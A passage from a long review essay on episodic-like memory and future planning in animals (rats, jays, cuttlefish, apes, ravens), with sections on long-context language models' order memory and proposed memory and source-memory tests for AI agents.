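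The more ambitious rat experiments use smells. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024), in *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory and a follow-up. Rats smelled a list of 4 to 11 scented lids, one at a time, and then had to choose the third-last smell over another from the list. They could not tell when a list would end, so they could not know which smell would be correct when they met it. In a separate task, the rats foraged in a maze where unscented lids covered the food. Once, the lids in the maze were scented, and after four of them the rats were unexpectedly given a choice between the third-last smell and another. They chose correctly both immediately and after 15 minutes.

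The rats might still have treated any series of scented lids as the start of a memory test. To check this, the researchers gave them one list in the usual arena and another in an unfamiliar place, then offered them the third-last smell from each list. The rats chose the one from the usual arena. Sheridan and colleagues conclude that rats do not automatically prepare for a test when they smell lids somewhere new. However, the rats may have memorised both lists and preferred the one from the usual arena, where the lists had always counted in the test.

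The follow-up removed another possible trigger by using 23 scents the rats had never smelled in training. All seven rats chose correctly on their only trial, which would happen by chance 1 time in 128. Food was under both lids, but a metal grate blocked it under the wrong one, so the rats could not use the smell of chocolate to choose.

Sheridan and colleagues say that the rats "replay" the series of smells in memory to find the right one. The behaviour doesn't require replay, since a rat could instead keep a running record of the last three smells and drop the oldest each time it met a new one. But doing this while foraging, with no reason to expect a test, would still show memory for incidental details and their order.

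### Jays and marked cups

Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory*, tested seven birds. The jays first watched an experimenter hide a mealworm under one of four identical cups and then picked a cup, so only its position mattered. For the test, each cup had a different marker, such as a coloured shape on the front. A jay saw five mealworms go under one cup and then spent ten minutes outside. When it came back, the cups were empty, in a new place and in a random order, so only the marker could identify the right one. Over 20 tests, the birds chose the right cup significantly more often than the 25% expected by chance (p < 0.001).

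The jays also had between five and ten practice trials with the marked cups just before each test, and might have learned to rely on the markers then. To check this, the experimenter ran a control task, rearranging the cups out of the birds' sight and rewarding them for following the marker. The jays kept choosing by position in all five trials. This shows that they preferred position when both cues were available, but they could still have been paying attention to the markers. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the jays probably expected some kind of memory test. However, the birds could not foresee that position would become useless and the markers would matter.

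Davies and Clayton also list positive results in dogs, cats and dolphins. The dolphins recalled where something had happened and which person had been involved, though they had not been trained to attend to either. A lifetime of other training may have helped them.

### Short delays, familiarity and a surprise that wears off

Most of these tests concern something that has only just happened. Kunčická and colleagues consider this a shared weakness because the animal may be using short-term memory, which lasts for seconds or tens of seconds. They make an exception for the odour experiment with a 15-minute delay, and the jays' ten-minute delay also seems long enough. Zentall replies that even a very recent event can call for episodic memory, as when a person at the front door cannot find the keys and mentally retraces the last few minutes. That is reasonable, but the person has usually stopped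 thinking about the keys, whereas a pigeon that answers straight after pecking may still be representing the peck.

Familiarity is another possible explanation, since an animal might choose whichever smell seems more or less recent. The test with novel scents used only four lids, so the correct smell was always the second. A rat that picked the older of the two smells would be right two times in three, and seven such rats would all be right about 6% of the time. However, the rats are unlikely to have learned this rule, because it would have failed on most of the longer lists in training. A rat might instead learn how strong its memory of the third-last smell usually is. But in an earlier version of the list task, rats still did well when the experimenters changed the intervals between smells, which counts against this explanation.

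Another experiment that Crystal reviews gives the clearest evidence that familiarity does not explain the rats' choices. Rats learned that a smell brought food only the first time they met it in a particular arena. A rat might meet strawberry in arena A, then strawberry followed by blueberry in arena B, and then return to A to choose between them. Blueberry is correct because it is new to A, but a rat that avoids familiar smells would choose strawberry, which it met less recently. In such tests with 32 smells, rats were right 80% of the time. But they had learned to expect these choices, so the experiment controls for familiarity without testing memory by surprise.

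A question is also unexpected only the first time it is asked. Sheridan and colleagues got only one answer from each rat. The rats in the lidocaine study had four probes each, a week apart, so the later probes may have surprised them less. Davies and colleagues gave each jay three tests and found no effect of trial number, but with so few birds they could have missed one.

### Knowing how one came to know

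Source memory is memory for how one acquired a piece of information, such as by seeing something or hearing about it. Testing it is another way to find out whether an animal remembers more than the content of an event. Crystal and his colleagues let rats find chocolate in two arms of a maze. Each rat walked to the chocolate in one arm, and an experimenter placed it beside the chocolate in the other. When the rat returned later, only the arm it had walked to held more chocolate. Rats went back to that arm more often than to the other chocolate arm, and still did so after two days, when they had forgotten which arms had held ordinary food. After seven days, they also went back to the other chocolate arm. They seem to have remembered where the chocolate was but forgotten how they got there.

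Kunčická and colleagues point out that a rat could again rely on a ready-made action, deciding on its first visit which arm was worth returning to and forgetting the other. To rule this out, Crystal and Alford changed the task so that either arm might refill. Which one refilled depended on whether there was chocolate in the centre of the maze at the start of the second visit, which the rats could not know in advance. They still chose correctly. Experimenters can therefore use an unpredictable question for some of the same purposes as an unexpected one, and it remains unpredictable when repeated. A rat could still prepare two conditional actions, one for each cue, but this becomes less practical as the number of possible questions grows. Indiana University reports further work on rats' memory for context, published in January 2026, in which the animals smelled two lists of odours in two different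 settings.

Monkeys can remember an item but forget its source. *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* (Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves, 2020) describes a study in which rhesus monkeys touched one picture and classified another as a bird, fish, flower or person. Some monkeys then had to find the picture they had touched, and others the one they had classified, from a set that also included two new pictures. They succeeded after a short delay, but after a long one they confused the two earlier pictures while still avoiding the new ones.

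Billard and colleagues trained cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube and another after smelling crab in the water. All nine chose the right panel after an hour, and eight did after three hours. With a shrimp instead of a crab, they did no better than chance, so they had probably learned about crabs rather than about seeing and smelling. The researchers then trained cuttlefish with crabs, fish and shrimp. When tested with a new item after a three-hour delay, all five animals chose correctly, which had a 1 in 32 probability of happening by chance.

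Billard and colleagues consider this question unexpected because the item was new and the question came after a delay. But the cuttlefish had answered the same question many times in training, and could have decided on a panel as soon as they smelled the new item. The researchers also note that the animals may have relied on the familiarity of whichever sense they had last used. The study is better evidence that cuttlefish can distinguish seeing from smelling than that they recall an event.

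### A novel in the context window

If the full transcript is still in an agent's context window, an unexpected question tests only reading, as in the server example, though the agent may still get the answer wrong. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages, and asked which passage came first. For comparison, 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days answered similar questions.

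People were close to chance when the passages were near each other and did better when they were far apart. The models showed the same pattern and got at least 70% correct on distant passages. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people, but the larger one did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

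Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences to test whether the models knew the book from training or worked out the order from the plot. Accuracy hardly changed. They traced much of the ability to a single attention head, a component that draws information from earlier text into the model's processing of later text. This head carried a signal of roughly where in the book each passage had been. Removing the signal while the model read the two passages lowered accuracy by 10–15%, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

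This resembles an unexpected question in one respect, because the models process text from left to right and had processed the whole novel before they reached the question. But they still had access to every word of the book, while the human readers had to rely on what they remembered up to a month later. The similar pattern of errors does not show that people and models remember in the same way, since any system that tracks position slightly inaccurately will confuse nearby passages more often than distant ones.

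### Asking after the notes are closed

The question tests memory when the agent had to decide what to keep before the question existed. Suppose an agent has to pick a room for a workshop and can keep notes of up to 60 words. While it works, eight small things happen that do not affect the choice. For example, one floor plan opens only on the second attempt, and one room has been renamed. The experimenter assigns these events to rooms at random, so general knowledge does not help. Once the agent has picked a room, the software deletes the transcript and locks the notes. The experimenter then draws one of the eight events and asks which of four rooms it involved.

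An agent with no useful notes would be right 25% of the time. If its notes covered three of the eight events, its accuracy should be 3/8 + (5/8 × 1/4), or about 53%. But any 60 words from the transcript might improve accuracy somewhat. If 60 words taken at random covered one event on average, accuracy would be 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/4), or about 34%. The agent's choices about what to write would then account for the difference between 34% and 53%.

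An experimenter can do two things with an AI agent that are impossible with a jay. First, the experimenter can read the agent's notes beforehand and predict which questions it will get right. If it also does well on events it never wrote down, the information has reached the agent in some other way. Second, the experimenter can give the same notes to eight copies of the agent and ask each copy a different question, so that every question is unexpected.

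The agent may still expect a test, since its training data probably include descriptions of memory tests, and it might write down odd details just in case. Adding a second group of agents that are told the question before they start would help to show whether this matters. If the agents without warning do just as well, they either anticipated the test or had so much space that they did not need to choose what to record.

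A low score is harder to interpret, because a sensible agent would leave out the fact that the floor plan opened late. That detail has no bearing on the workshop and takes up words that could record something useful. An agent has more reason to record events that might matter later, such as a door that would not lock, but it can also more easily foresee being asked about them. The experimenter could include both kinds of event and report the scores separately.

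To test source memory, an experimenter could have the agent record how many seats there are in each of twelve rooms. The agent counts the seats on a floor plan for four rooms, gets the number from a colleague for another four, and infers it from a lunch order for the rest, assuming one lunch per seat. The experimenter assigns rooms to these groups at random. After deleting the transcript, the experimenter reveals one of three problems. The floor plans may be out of date, the colleague may have been reading last year's list, or the lunch orders may include ten spare meals. The agent can then recheck four rooms.

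An agent that guessed would find 1.3 of the four affected rooms on average. An agent that had only marked which numbers it considered "verified" would find all four if the floor plans were wrong. If the colleague was wrong, the same agent could not tell the colleague's rooms from those with a lunch order, and would find two on average. An agent that had recorded every source would find all four whichever source was wrong. As in Crystal and Alford's maze, the agent does not know in advance which source will matter, so recording only which numbers it trusts is not enough.

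The agent's choice of rooms to recheck is better evidence than anything it says about how it knows each number. The experimenter should also ask for the numbers themselves, since an agent, like the monkeys, might remember an item but forget its source.

A harder version could add misleading information. *False memories in cuttlefish* describes false memories as failures to track sources, in which details of a later event become attached to an earlier one. After the agent records a number from its colleague, it could receive a message mentioning a floor plan of the same room. If it later treats the colleague's number as its own count, it has made the same kind of mistake.

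## Hiding food for tomorrow

An animal can pass many memory tests by deciding in advance what to do, without recalling anything during the test. In a planning test, experimenters are looking for decisions made in advance, but it is difficult to tell whether the animal acted on an expectation or followed a habit or an appetite. The best-known attempt to show that an animal acts on an expectation is still the two-room experiment, in which scrub-jays hid nuts in the room where they had gone without breakfast. Caroline Raby and her colleagues at the University of Cambridge published it in 2007, along with a second experiment that is harder to explain without expectation.

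### Two rooms and one evening

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the first experiment. Eight jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. Each evening they ate powdered pine nuts, then had no food overnight. In the morning, an experimenter put each bird in one of the two end rooms for two hours. One end room always contained breakfast and the other never did. For the rest of the day, the birds could eat freely. Each bird spent three mornings in each end room. On the evening of the sixth day, it got whole pine nuts instead of powder and could hide them in trays of sand in both end rooms. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

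Jays can't hide powder, so before the last evening they couldn't hide food in either room and learn the next morning how useful it was. Accounts of the experiment differ on this. Zentall describes the birds as hiding food every night, in which case they could have learned by trial and error where hiding it was useful. But Amodio and colleagues state that the jays could cache only once, at the test. One of those colleagues, Nicola Clayton, also worked on the original experiments. The use of powder supports their account, since it would have had little purpose if the birds could hide food all week.

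A jay might also have put its nuts in the room without breakfast because it associated that room with hunger. If hunger makes jays want to store food, a place that reminds them of hunger might do so too, even if they aren't thinking about the next morning. In the second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, with peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other, so neither room was particularly associated with hunger. When the jays were given both foods to hide, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. An urge to store food in one room can't produce this pattern, so the food that each room had provided must have influenced what the birds hid there.

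The psychologist Sara Shettleworth said at the time that these were the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning, according to Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*. She later proposed one of the two main alternatives to that conclusion.

### Storing a food the bird does not want

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, non-human animals cannot act for a future need they do not feel now. Raby's jays would be hungry in the morning, but they may also have had some appetite in the evening. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the jays were acting on a present need, although appetite alone would not explain their choice of room.

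A stricter test has to make the animal want one thing now and another later. Experimenters can do this with specific satiety. A jay that has just eaten its fill of peanuts loses interest in them but still wants kibble. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes a 2007 experiment in which Correia, Dickinson and Clayton fed scrub-jays one food before the birds could hide anything, and the other before they could recover what they had hidden. A jay that ate peanuts first would want kibble while hiding food, but by the time it recovered its stores, it would be full of kibble and want peanuts.

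On the first trial, the jays hid less of the food they had just eaten, consistent with their present appetite. On the second and third trials, they switched to hiding the food they would want later. Cheke and Clayton then reported that Eurasian jays can store food for two different future appetites.

The first trial should not count as a failure of foresight, because the birds could not have known that someone would feed them kibble before they recovered their food. By the second trial they could know this, but they had also recovered one set of stores and found that they wanted the peanuts and not the kibble. A bird that looked ahead would therefore switch foods on the second trial, but so would a bird that simply repeated whatever had turned out well.

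The satiety experiments show that a jay's present appetite doesn't dictate what it stores, which refutes one reading of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The hypothesis also makes a more interesting claim, that animals cannot anticipate a need, and a bird that has learned from its last recovery may not be anticipating anything. To test this claim, an experimenter could let the birds learn what they will eat each morning without ever recovering stored food, and then count only the first time they hide any. This would combine Raby's single evening of hiding with Correia's control of appetite.

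### Two explanations that need no foresight

The mnemonic association hypothesis attributes the satiety results to learning that happens when a jay recovers its food. Under this hypothesis, a jay hides peanuts in a tray and later finds and enjoys them there. Finding them reminds the jay that it put them in that tray, and it associates the remembered action with the good result. The next time it has peanuts and the same tray, it is more likely to hide them there.

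This hypothesis still requires the jay to have episodic-like memory, though not foresight. The reward comes long after the action, and the jay can connect the two only if it remembers what it hid, where and when. It would make that connection by thinking back when it recovers the food, whereas on the planning account it thinks ahead when it hides the food.

*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes another result that learning at recovery can explain. De Kort and colleagues let jays hide worms in tray A while a clear cover closed tray B. The next day, both trays were open. The experimenters had moved four birds' worms from A to B and left the other four birds' worms in A. After two such trials, the jays could hide worms in either tray. The birds whose worms had been moved mostly used B, while the others mostly used A.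 In another study, scrub-jays stopped hiding a food that was always spoiled when they came back for it. Foresight could also produce both changes, so neither experiment favours one explanation over the other.

Learning at recovery cannot explain Raby's results, though, because her jays had never recovered any food they had hidden in those rooms. Shettleworth's compensatory caching hypothesis can explain them. Under this hypothesis, birds tend to hide a food where they have seldom come across it. Amodio and colleagues propose a mechanism in which the bird has a weight for each food in each place, and hides more of a food where its weight is higher. The weights start out equal, and the weight for peanuts in a room falls when the bird comes across peanuts there. The bird can therefore choose where to hide food using these records of its past experience, without any expectation about tomorrow.

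Breakfast in one of Raby's rooms would lower the weight for that room, so the bird would hide the nuts in the other. Peanuts in one room and kibble in the other would lower a different weight in each, producing the crossed pattern of the second experiment. But the hypothesis does not explain the satiety experiments, where the important change was in the birds' appetite at recovery, not in where they had found food.

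Someone who rejects foresight therefore needs both explanations, whereas foresight alone accounts for all these results. This favors foresight, but perhaps only slightly. Animals certainly learn from the results of their actions, and a tendency to spread food around would be useful to a bird that lives on hidden stores, so both could easily operate in the same bird. A more useful test would be a situation in which foresight and one of these explanations predict different behavior.

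### Nine days that set the explanations against each other

Amodio and colleagues created such a situation for Eurasian jays, which visited one of three rooms each morning. The room changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle. In the simpler of their two experiments, half the birds had the schedule below. The visits on days 10 to 12 never took place, but a bird that has learned the pattern should expect them.

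| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

By the end of day 9, a bird has found food on two of three visits to each of rooms A and C, but on only one of three visits to room B. A compensatory cacher should therefore put most of its food in B. A planner should expect to be in A without food on day 10, in B with food on day 11, and in C without food on day 12. It should therefore avoid B and store food in A if it prepares only for the next day, or in both A and C if it prepares for all three days.

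The two predictions conflict because three is an odd number. Each time a bird returns to a room after three days, the food has switched between present and absent. After three visits, the bird has found food either on the first and third visits or only on the second. The fourth visit will bring whichever outcome has been rarer, so a room that has usually had food will be empty. The same arithmetic applies to any subject, so the schedule could also test an AI agent.

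The other half of the birds started with an empty bowl, which reversed the predictions. For them, B had food twice and the other rooms once. A compensatory cacher should cache in A and C, and a planner should cache in B, the only room due to be empty in the next three days. A bird that simply preferred the second room in the sequence would look like a compensatory cacher on one schedule and a planner on the other.

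Each morning visit lasted 15 minutes, and any food was powdered. About three hours after the last visit, the jay could enter all three rooms, each with a tray of sand, and hide whole nuts.

In the first version, every room had food every time, and the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. Six birds reached the test, but one hid nothing and another hid only one nut. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of where the birds would hide the nuts. The best model, with a probability of 99.7%, included a separate food preference for each bird but no effect of room. One jay, Lisbon, hid all seven of its nuts where a bird planning ahead would have hidden them. But in the second version, which used the schedule above, Lisbon hid seven of its eight nuts in a room where a bird planning ahead would have expected to find food.

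The second version was meant to be easier for the birds, since they only had to keep track of whether there was food. Amodio and colleagues registered their plan for it in advance. The table shows how many nuts each of the six jays hid, with the rooms labelled in the order that bird first visited them.

| Jay | First day | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | food | 3 | 2 | 2 |
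| Caracas | food | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Quito | food | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Wellington | no food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | no food | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Lisbon | no food | 0 | 1 | 7 |

A model in which the birds ignored the room again did best, with a probability of 72%. Compensatory caching had a probability of 16% and foresight 0.2%. The compensatory caching hypothesis is that birds make up for an uneven supply in the past. These birds mostly took no account of that unevenness, although an even spread might look like what the hypothesis predicts.

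The evidence for this ranking is limited. The even spread was only 4.5 times as probable as compensatory caching, which is weak evidence. Compensatory caching was about 80 times as probable as foresight, but that ratio depends largely on three birds that hid 26 nuts between them. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that their design could have missed moderate effects.

The prediction for foresight also assumes that the jays had worked out the pattern. A bird could plan without knowing the pattern if it expected each room to have food about as often as in the past. It would then expect food in A two times in three and in B one time in three, so it would store its nuts in B, just as a compensatory cacher would. Had the jays filled room B, the result would have counted against a planner that knew the pattern, but not against planning in general. Before treating that result as evidence against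 planning, an experimenter would have to show that the birds knew the pattern, for example by checking whether they were quicker to enter a room on days when it was due to have food.

The Eurasian jays may also have had little reason to prepare, even if they foresaw exactly what was coming. Raby's birds had gone without food all night and faced two more hours without it. The Eurasian jays had been without their normal food for about an hour and a half, and faced only another 15 minutes without food if the room was empty. Amodio and colleagues mention other differences that could matter. Their jays lived in a group and could watch other birds using the same rooms. Wild Eurasian jays also mostly store acorns, so they may never encounter such rapid changes in where food is available.

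### Canada jays and the limits of what jays prepare for

Robert Martin and his colleagues used Raby's simpler procedure with Canada jays, which survive northern winters on food they have hidden. They report in *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) that the birds stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what scrub-jays had done.

This result contradicts foresight and compensatory caching equally, because both predict that the birds will favour the room without breakfast. A bird might favour the room where it ate if it had come to like that room or had learned that food stays safe there. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few. A small sample can easily hide a real effect, but it doesn't explain as well why the birds favoured the room with breakfast. Jay species may also differ, in which case Raby's results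 may hold for scrub-jays but not for jays in general.

In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that the jays chose to store food in conifers, which help to preserve it, hid their stores from birds that might steal them, and adjusted the nutrients in what they stored. All of these habits help a bird get through the winter, but natural selection or ordinary learning could have produced them without the bird expecting anything. Martin's birds failed only when they had to prepare for a short, predictable period without food.

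Scrub-jays also ignore some relevant facts about the future when they hide food. Thom and Clayton gave eight birds mealworms, which decay quickly, and three trays to hide them in. The birds got one tray back after an hour, one after 25 hours and one after 49 hours, and each bird had eight trials to learn this schedule. A jay that looked ahead would have reason to prefer the tray returned first, since the worms would be fresher and a thief would normally have had less time to find them. But the birds hid about as many worms in the tray returned last (p = 0.904). A second experiment compared delays of 7 minutes and 26 hours and again found no significant difference.

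These jays may not have learned when each tray came back, or they may not have cared. Thom and Clayton point out that scrub-jays keep hiding food even when they never get any of it back. It is therefore hard to tell from the amount a jay hides whether it expects to benefit. This is one reason to test animals with objects they have no natural urge to store, such as tools.

### A simulated jay with no foresight

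Arguments about what simple learning can explain are often vague because they don't specify exactly what the simple learner does. Brea and colleagues specified one by building a simulated jay with three main parts, none of which represents a future situation. They tested it on computer versions of 28 published experiments, using the same delays, foods and numbers of birds as the originals.

The first part gives the simulated jay a separate hunger level, between 0 and 1, for each food. Eating peanuts soon lowers its hunger for peanuts but not for kibble, so specific satiety follows directly. The hungrier the bird is for a food, the more likely it is to eat it and to hide it.

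The second part is a memory of what the bird has hidden. When the bird hides a cricket in a tray, the first of seven layers links the tray's appearance and position to the food "cricket". As the days pass, this link moves from layer to layer. The first layer holds memories less than a day old, the fourth holds those three to four days old, and the seventh holds those more than 15 days old. When the bird sees the tray again, "cricket" becomes active in whichever layer the link has reached, and that layer shows how old the cricket is.

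The bird also has an expected freshness v for each food in each layer. When it digs something up, v changes by α(F − v), where F is 1 for fresh food and 0 for spoiled food, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose v for three-day-old crickets is 0.8 and α is 0.5. After the bird digs up one spoiled cricket of that age, v falls to 0.4, and after a second it falls to 0.2. The bird will now avoid any cricket of that age, including one it hid before it learned that crickets spoil. This reproduces the change in preference in the cricket experiment described earlier, which had seemed the best evidence that jays use their memories flexibly.

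The third part produces what looks like planning. It consists of caching weights, one for each combination of food and tray feature, which make the bird more or less likely to hide that food there. They change in two ways. The first happens at recovery, when the bird looks for a food it remembers hiding. If w is the weight, then

- w falls by a fixed fraction of its value if the food has gone or has spoiled;
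- w rises by α × p × (1 − w) if the food is fresh, where p is how much the bird wants to eat that food at the time.

The equation expresses the mnemonic association hypothesis. In the satiety experiments, the difference in p between the two foods changes what the jay hides. For example, a jay might start with a weight of 0.4 for both peanuts and kibble, with α = 0.5. It is full of kibble when it recovers its stores, so p might be 0.8 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble. Finding a peanut raises the weight for peanuts by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, to 0.64, while finding a piece of kibble raises the weight for kibble by only 0.03. On the first trial, the weights are equal, so the bird hides the food it currently wants. On the next trial, the higher weight for peanuts can outweigh its lack of appetite for them.

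While the bird is very hungry for a food and can see a place to hide it, the weight for that food in that place also rises towards 1, at a rate of (1 − w)/τ. Brea and colleagues allowed τ to be anything from 100 to 500 minutes. At 300 minutes, a bird that stays very hungry through three two-hour mornings will close about 70% of the gap between its starting weight and 1. In the evening, it hides more nuts in the room where it got no breakfast. In Raby's second experiment, a bird in the peanut room is no longer hungry for peanuts but still wants kibble, so its weight for kibble rises in that room and it later brings kibble there. The bird has never recovered any food in either room, and it has no expectation about the next morning.

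This mechanism resembles compensatory caching but depends on hunger, which may explain why the results of Amodio and colleagues differed from Raby's. In the model, the weights rise only when hunger exceeds 0.99. Even with the fastest growth of hunger that Brea and colleagues allowed, a bird that starts with no hunger takes almost four hours without food to reach that level. Raby's birds had gone without food all night, whereas the Eurasian jays had gone without it for less than two hours. A simulated jay in the Eurasian jays' place would have kept the same weights and spread its nuts evenly, as most of the real jays did.

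### How well the model fits, and what follows

For comparison, Brea and colleagues built a second simulated jay that does look ahead. It has the same hunger and memory for hidden food as the first, but instead of caching weights it has a list of past events, which records which trays were present, how hungry the bird was and what it found. Before hiding food, this jay searches the list for earlier points that resemble its last three entries. It replays up to six of the entries that followed each one, as a prediction of what will happen next, and looks for the tray it is considering. If the food in that tray was fresh, the jay becomes more likely to use it, and if the food was missing or spoiled, it becomes less likely to.

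The model without foresight fitted the 28 experiments at least as well as the one that planned by replay. When Brea and colleagues held the caching weights constant, the fit to the planning experiments became worse, so changes in these weights contributed something that the rest of the model could not. This result rules out the argument that jays must have foresight because nothing simpler could produce their behaviour. But the planning model fitted about as well, so the comparison gives no reason to think that jays lack foresight.

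The good fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because Brea and colleagues mostly adjusted their models to each experiment separately. The models have between 8 and 45 parameters, with two fitted numbers for each, while one of Raby's experiments supplied only five figures to match. A model with that many adjustable numbers will fit five figures if its mechanism can shift behaviour in the right direction at all. When they used the same settings for all 28 experiments, the models could not capture how much the results varied between experiments, though some of that variation may be seasonal. They also knew Raby's results when they gave their simulated jay a tendency to store food where it had been hungry. The even spread in the experiment by Amodio and colleagues is a more independent success, because that experiment does not seem to be among the 28. The Canada jay results are a failure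 for the models, unless the small sample is to blame.

When the simulations included as many birds as were actually tested, about half of the runs matched the published pattern of significant and non-significant results. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90% did. If the model is roughly right, an honest repetition with six or eight jays will often fail even when the effect is real. Neither one success with eight birds nor one failure with six therefore deserves as much confidence as its fame suggests.

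To tell the two models apart, Brea and colleagues propose a new experiment, which they designed by running both kinds of simulated jay through it. They expect a moderate number of real birds to be enough. An experimenter could use the fact that the replay list preserves the order of events, while the caching weights are tied to a tray's position and appearance and contain nothing about what came before.

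Suppose a jay sees either a red tray or a blue tray in the morning and can hide worms in a white tray in the afternoon. After red mornings, the worms are still there the next day, but after blue mornings they are gone. The jay with caching weights would develop one middling tendency to use the white tray, whatever colour it had seen that morning. The jay with the replay list would find earlier mornings of the same colour, replay what followed, and hide more worms after red.

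If real jays did the same, the simpler model would be wrong as it stands. But the jays might still not be planning, because an animal can learn to treat a red tray as a signal to hide worms in the white one. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to change what happens to the worms, let the jay discover the change while it isn't hiding food, and see what it does with its next worm.

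## Keeping a tool for later use

Unlike jays, which have a natural urge to hide food, apes have no natural urge to store plastic tubes. A hoarding instinct is therefore unlikely to explain why an ape would carry a tube out of a room, keep it overnight and bring it back to the one place where it works. Tools bring a different difficulty, because an animal has to learn what a tool does before it can save it for later, and experimenters usually teach this by rewarding the animal for using it.

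### A spoon for the pudding

Tulving based his "spoon test" on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where only guests who brought a spoon may eat the chocolate pudding, and she doesn't have one. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. Kabadayi (2017), in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, lists the three requirements that Tulving set for the test in 2005. No present need should prompt the action, and the action should satisfy a need that arises later. Cues from the situation where the subject learned about the problem should also be absent when it acts, as the party is absent from the girl's bedroom.

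The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had proposed something similar for chimpanzees in 1922. A hungry ape would spend time in a room full of boxes, then in another room where food hung from the ceiling and it could not go back for a box. Köhler wanted to know whether, after a few rounds, the ape would bring a box with it. He thought that giving up a small reward at hand for the means to get a larger one would be a still greater achievement. He never ran the experiment, but both ideas reappear in later studies.

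The girl in the story has presumably eaten with spoons for years and may well like them, but that would not explain why she takes one to bed. An experiment modelled on the story should therefore show that the subject takes the object for use in a particular later situation, not because the object has been good to have in the past.

### Apes with tubes and hooks

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published the first such experiment in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the tool as a thin plastic pipe that an ape pushed into a slot, like a key, to release a bunch of grapes. The useless objects beside it were a dowel, a plastic dish and a bowl.

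In the test, the apes could see the grapes, but a barrier blocked the apparatus. Each ape had five minutes with the objects before the experimenters sent it to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return to the apparatus, which was now open. To get the grapes, it had to take the right tool to the waiting room, keep it and bring it back. The review *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* counts a trial as a success only if the ape did all of this, since an ape might pick up the tool just because it had used it to get food before.

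The apes brought back a suitable tool more often than they would have by chance. An orangutan named Dokana did so in 15 of 16 trials. When the researchers extended the delay to 14 hours, Dokana still succeeded more than half the time. A bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with the longer delay, better than with the short one.

In a third experiment, two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice. They saved the hook even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose. This rules out the simple explanation that seeing the apparatus triggered them to pick up its tool. The juice was meant to rule out another explanation, that the apes took the tool because they were hungry for fruit, but it does so only weakly, since an ape may well want juice both now and in an hour.

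Mulcahy and Call's most important control was a fourth experiment, with apes new to the study. An ape that returned with the hook got a reward without having to use it. If the earlier apes had only learned that carrying the tool brings food, the new apes should have learned it too. But they rarely brought the hook, and according to Lind they succeeded in 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the other experiments had been planning.

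That conclusion is too strong. In the third experiment, food came as soon as an ape used the hook. In the fourth, the ape picked up the hook, waited an hour, walked back and received food for no obvious reason. This connection would be harder for any animal that learns from reward. Two of the four apes never attempted the task, so their failure is weak evidence about why other apes had succeeded.

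### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Ravens also hide food, but they do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore gave them a tool task and a bartering task in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). They tested five hand-raised adults, four in each task. In the tool task, a stone of the right size released food from a box, and each bird had at least five training trials. In the bartering task, the birds exchanged a bottle cap for food from a person, with 35 training trials. The birds also had a chance to learn that three other objects were useless.

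Before the first stone test, each raven saw the baited box but had no stone. The experimenters then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, the bird could take one object from a tray, and 15 minutes after that the experimenters brought the box back. The bottle-cap task was similar, except that each trial had three choices in a row and the person holding the tray had never bartered with the birds. Later tests extended the delay to 17 hours, or added a small treat to the tray that was less attractive than the food the birds could get by waiting. The table lists the tests in the order the birds took them.

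| Delay before use | Treat on the tray | Took the stone | Took the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually used what they had taken. After the 17-hour delay, they got food with the stone in 89% of trials and with the bottle cap in 96%. In her ninth trial of the stone task, one bird invented a way to open the box without a stone, so Kabadayi and Osvath left her out of the later tool tests.

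Two results matter most for the claim that the ravens were planning. One is that they chose the right object in all eight first trials, counting each bird once per task. With four objects on the tray, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the birds had not formed a habit of taking the right object. The other result is that the birds took the treat about a quarter of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes to use the stone or bottle cap, but never when they could use it straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the object were simply attractive in itself.

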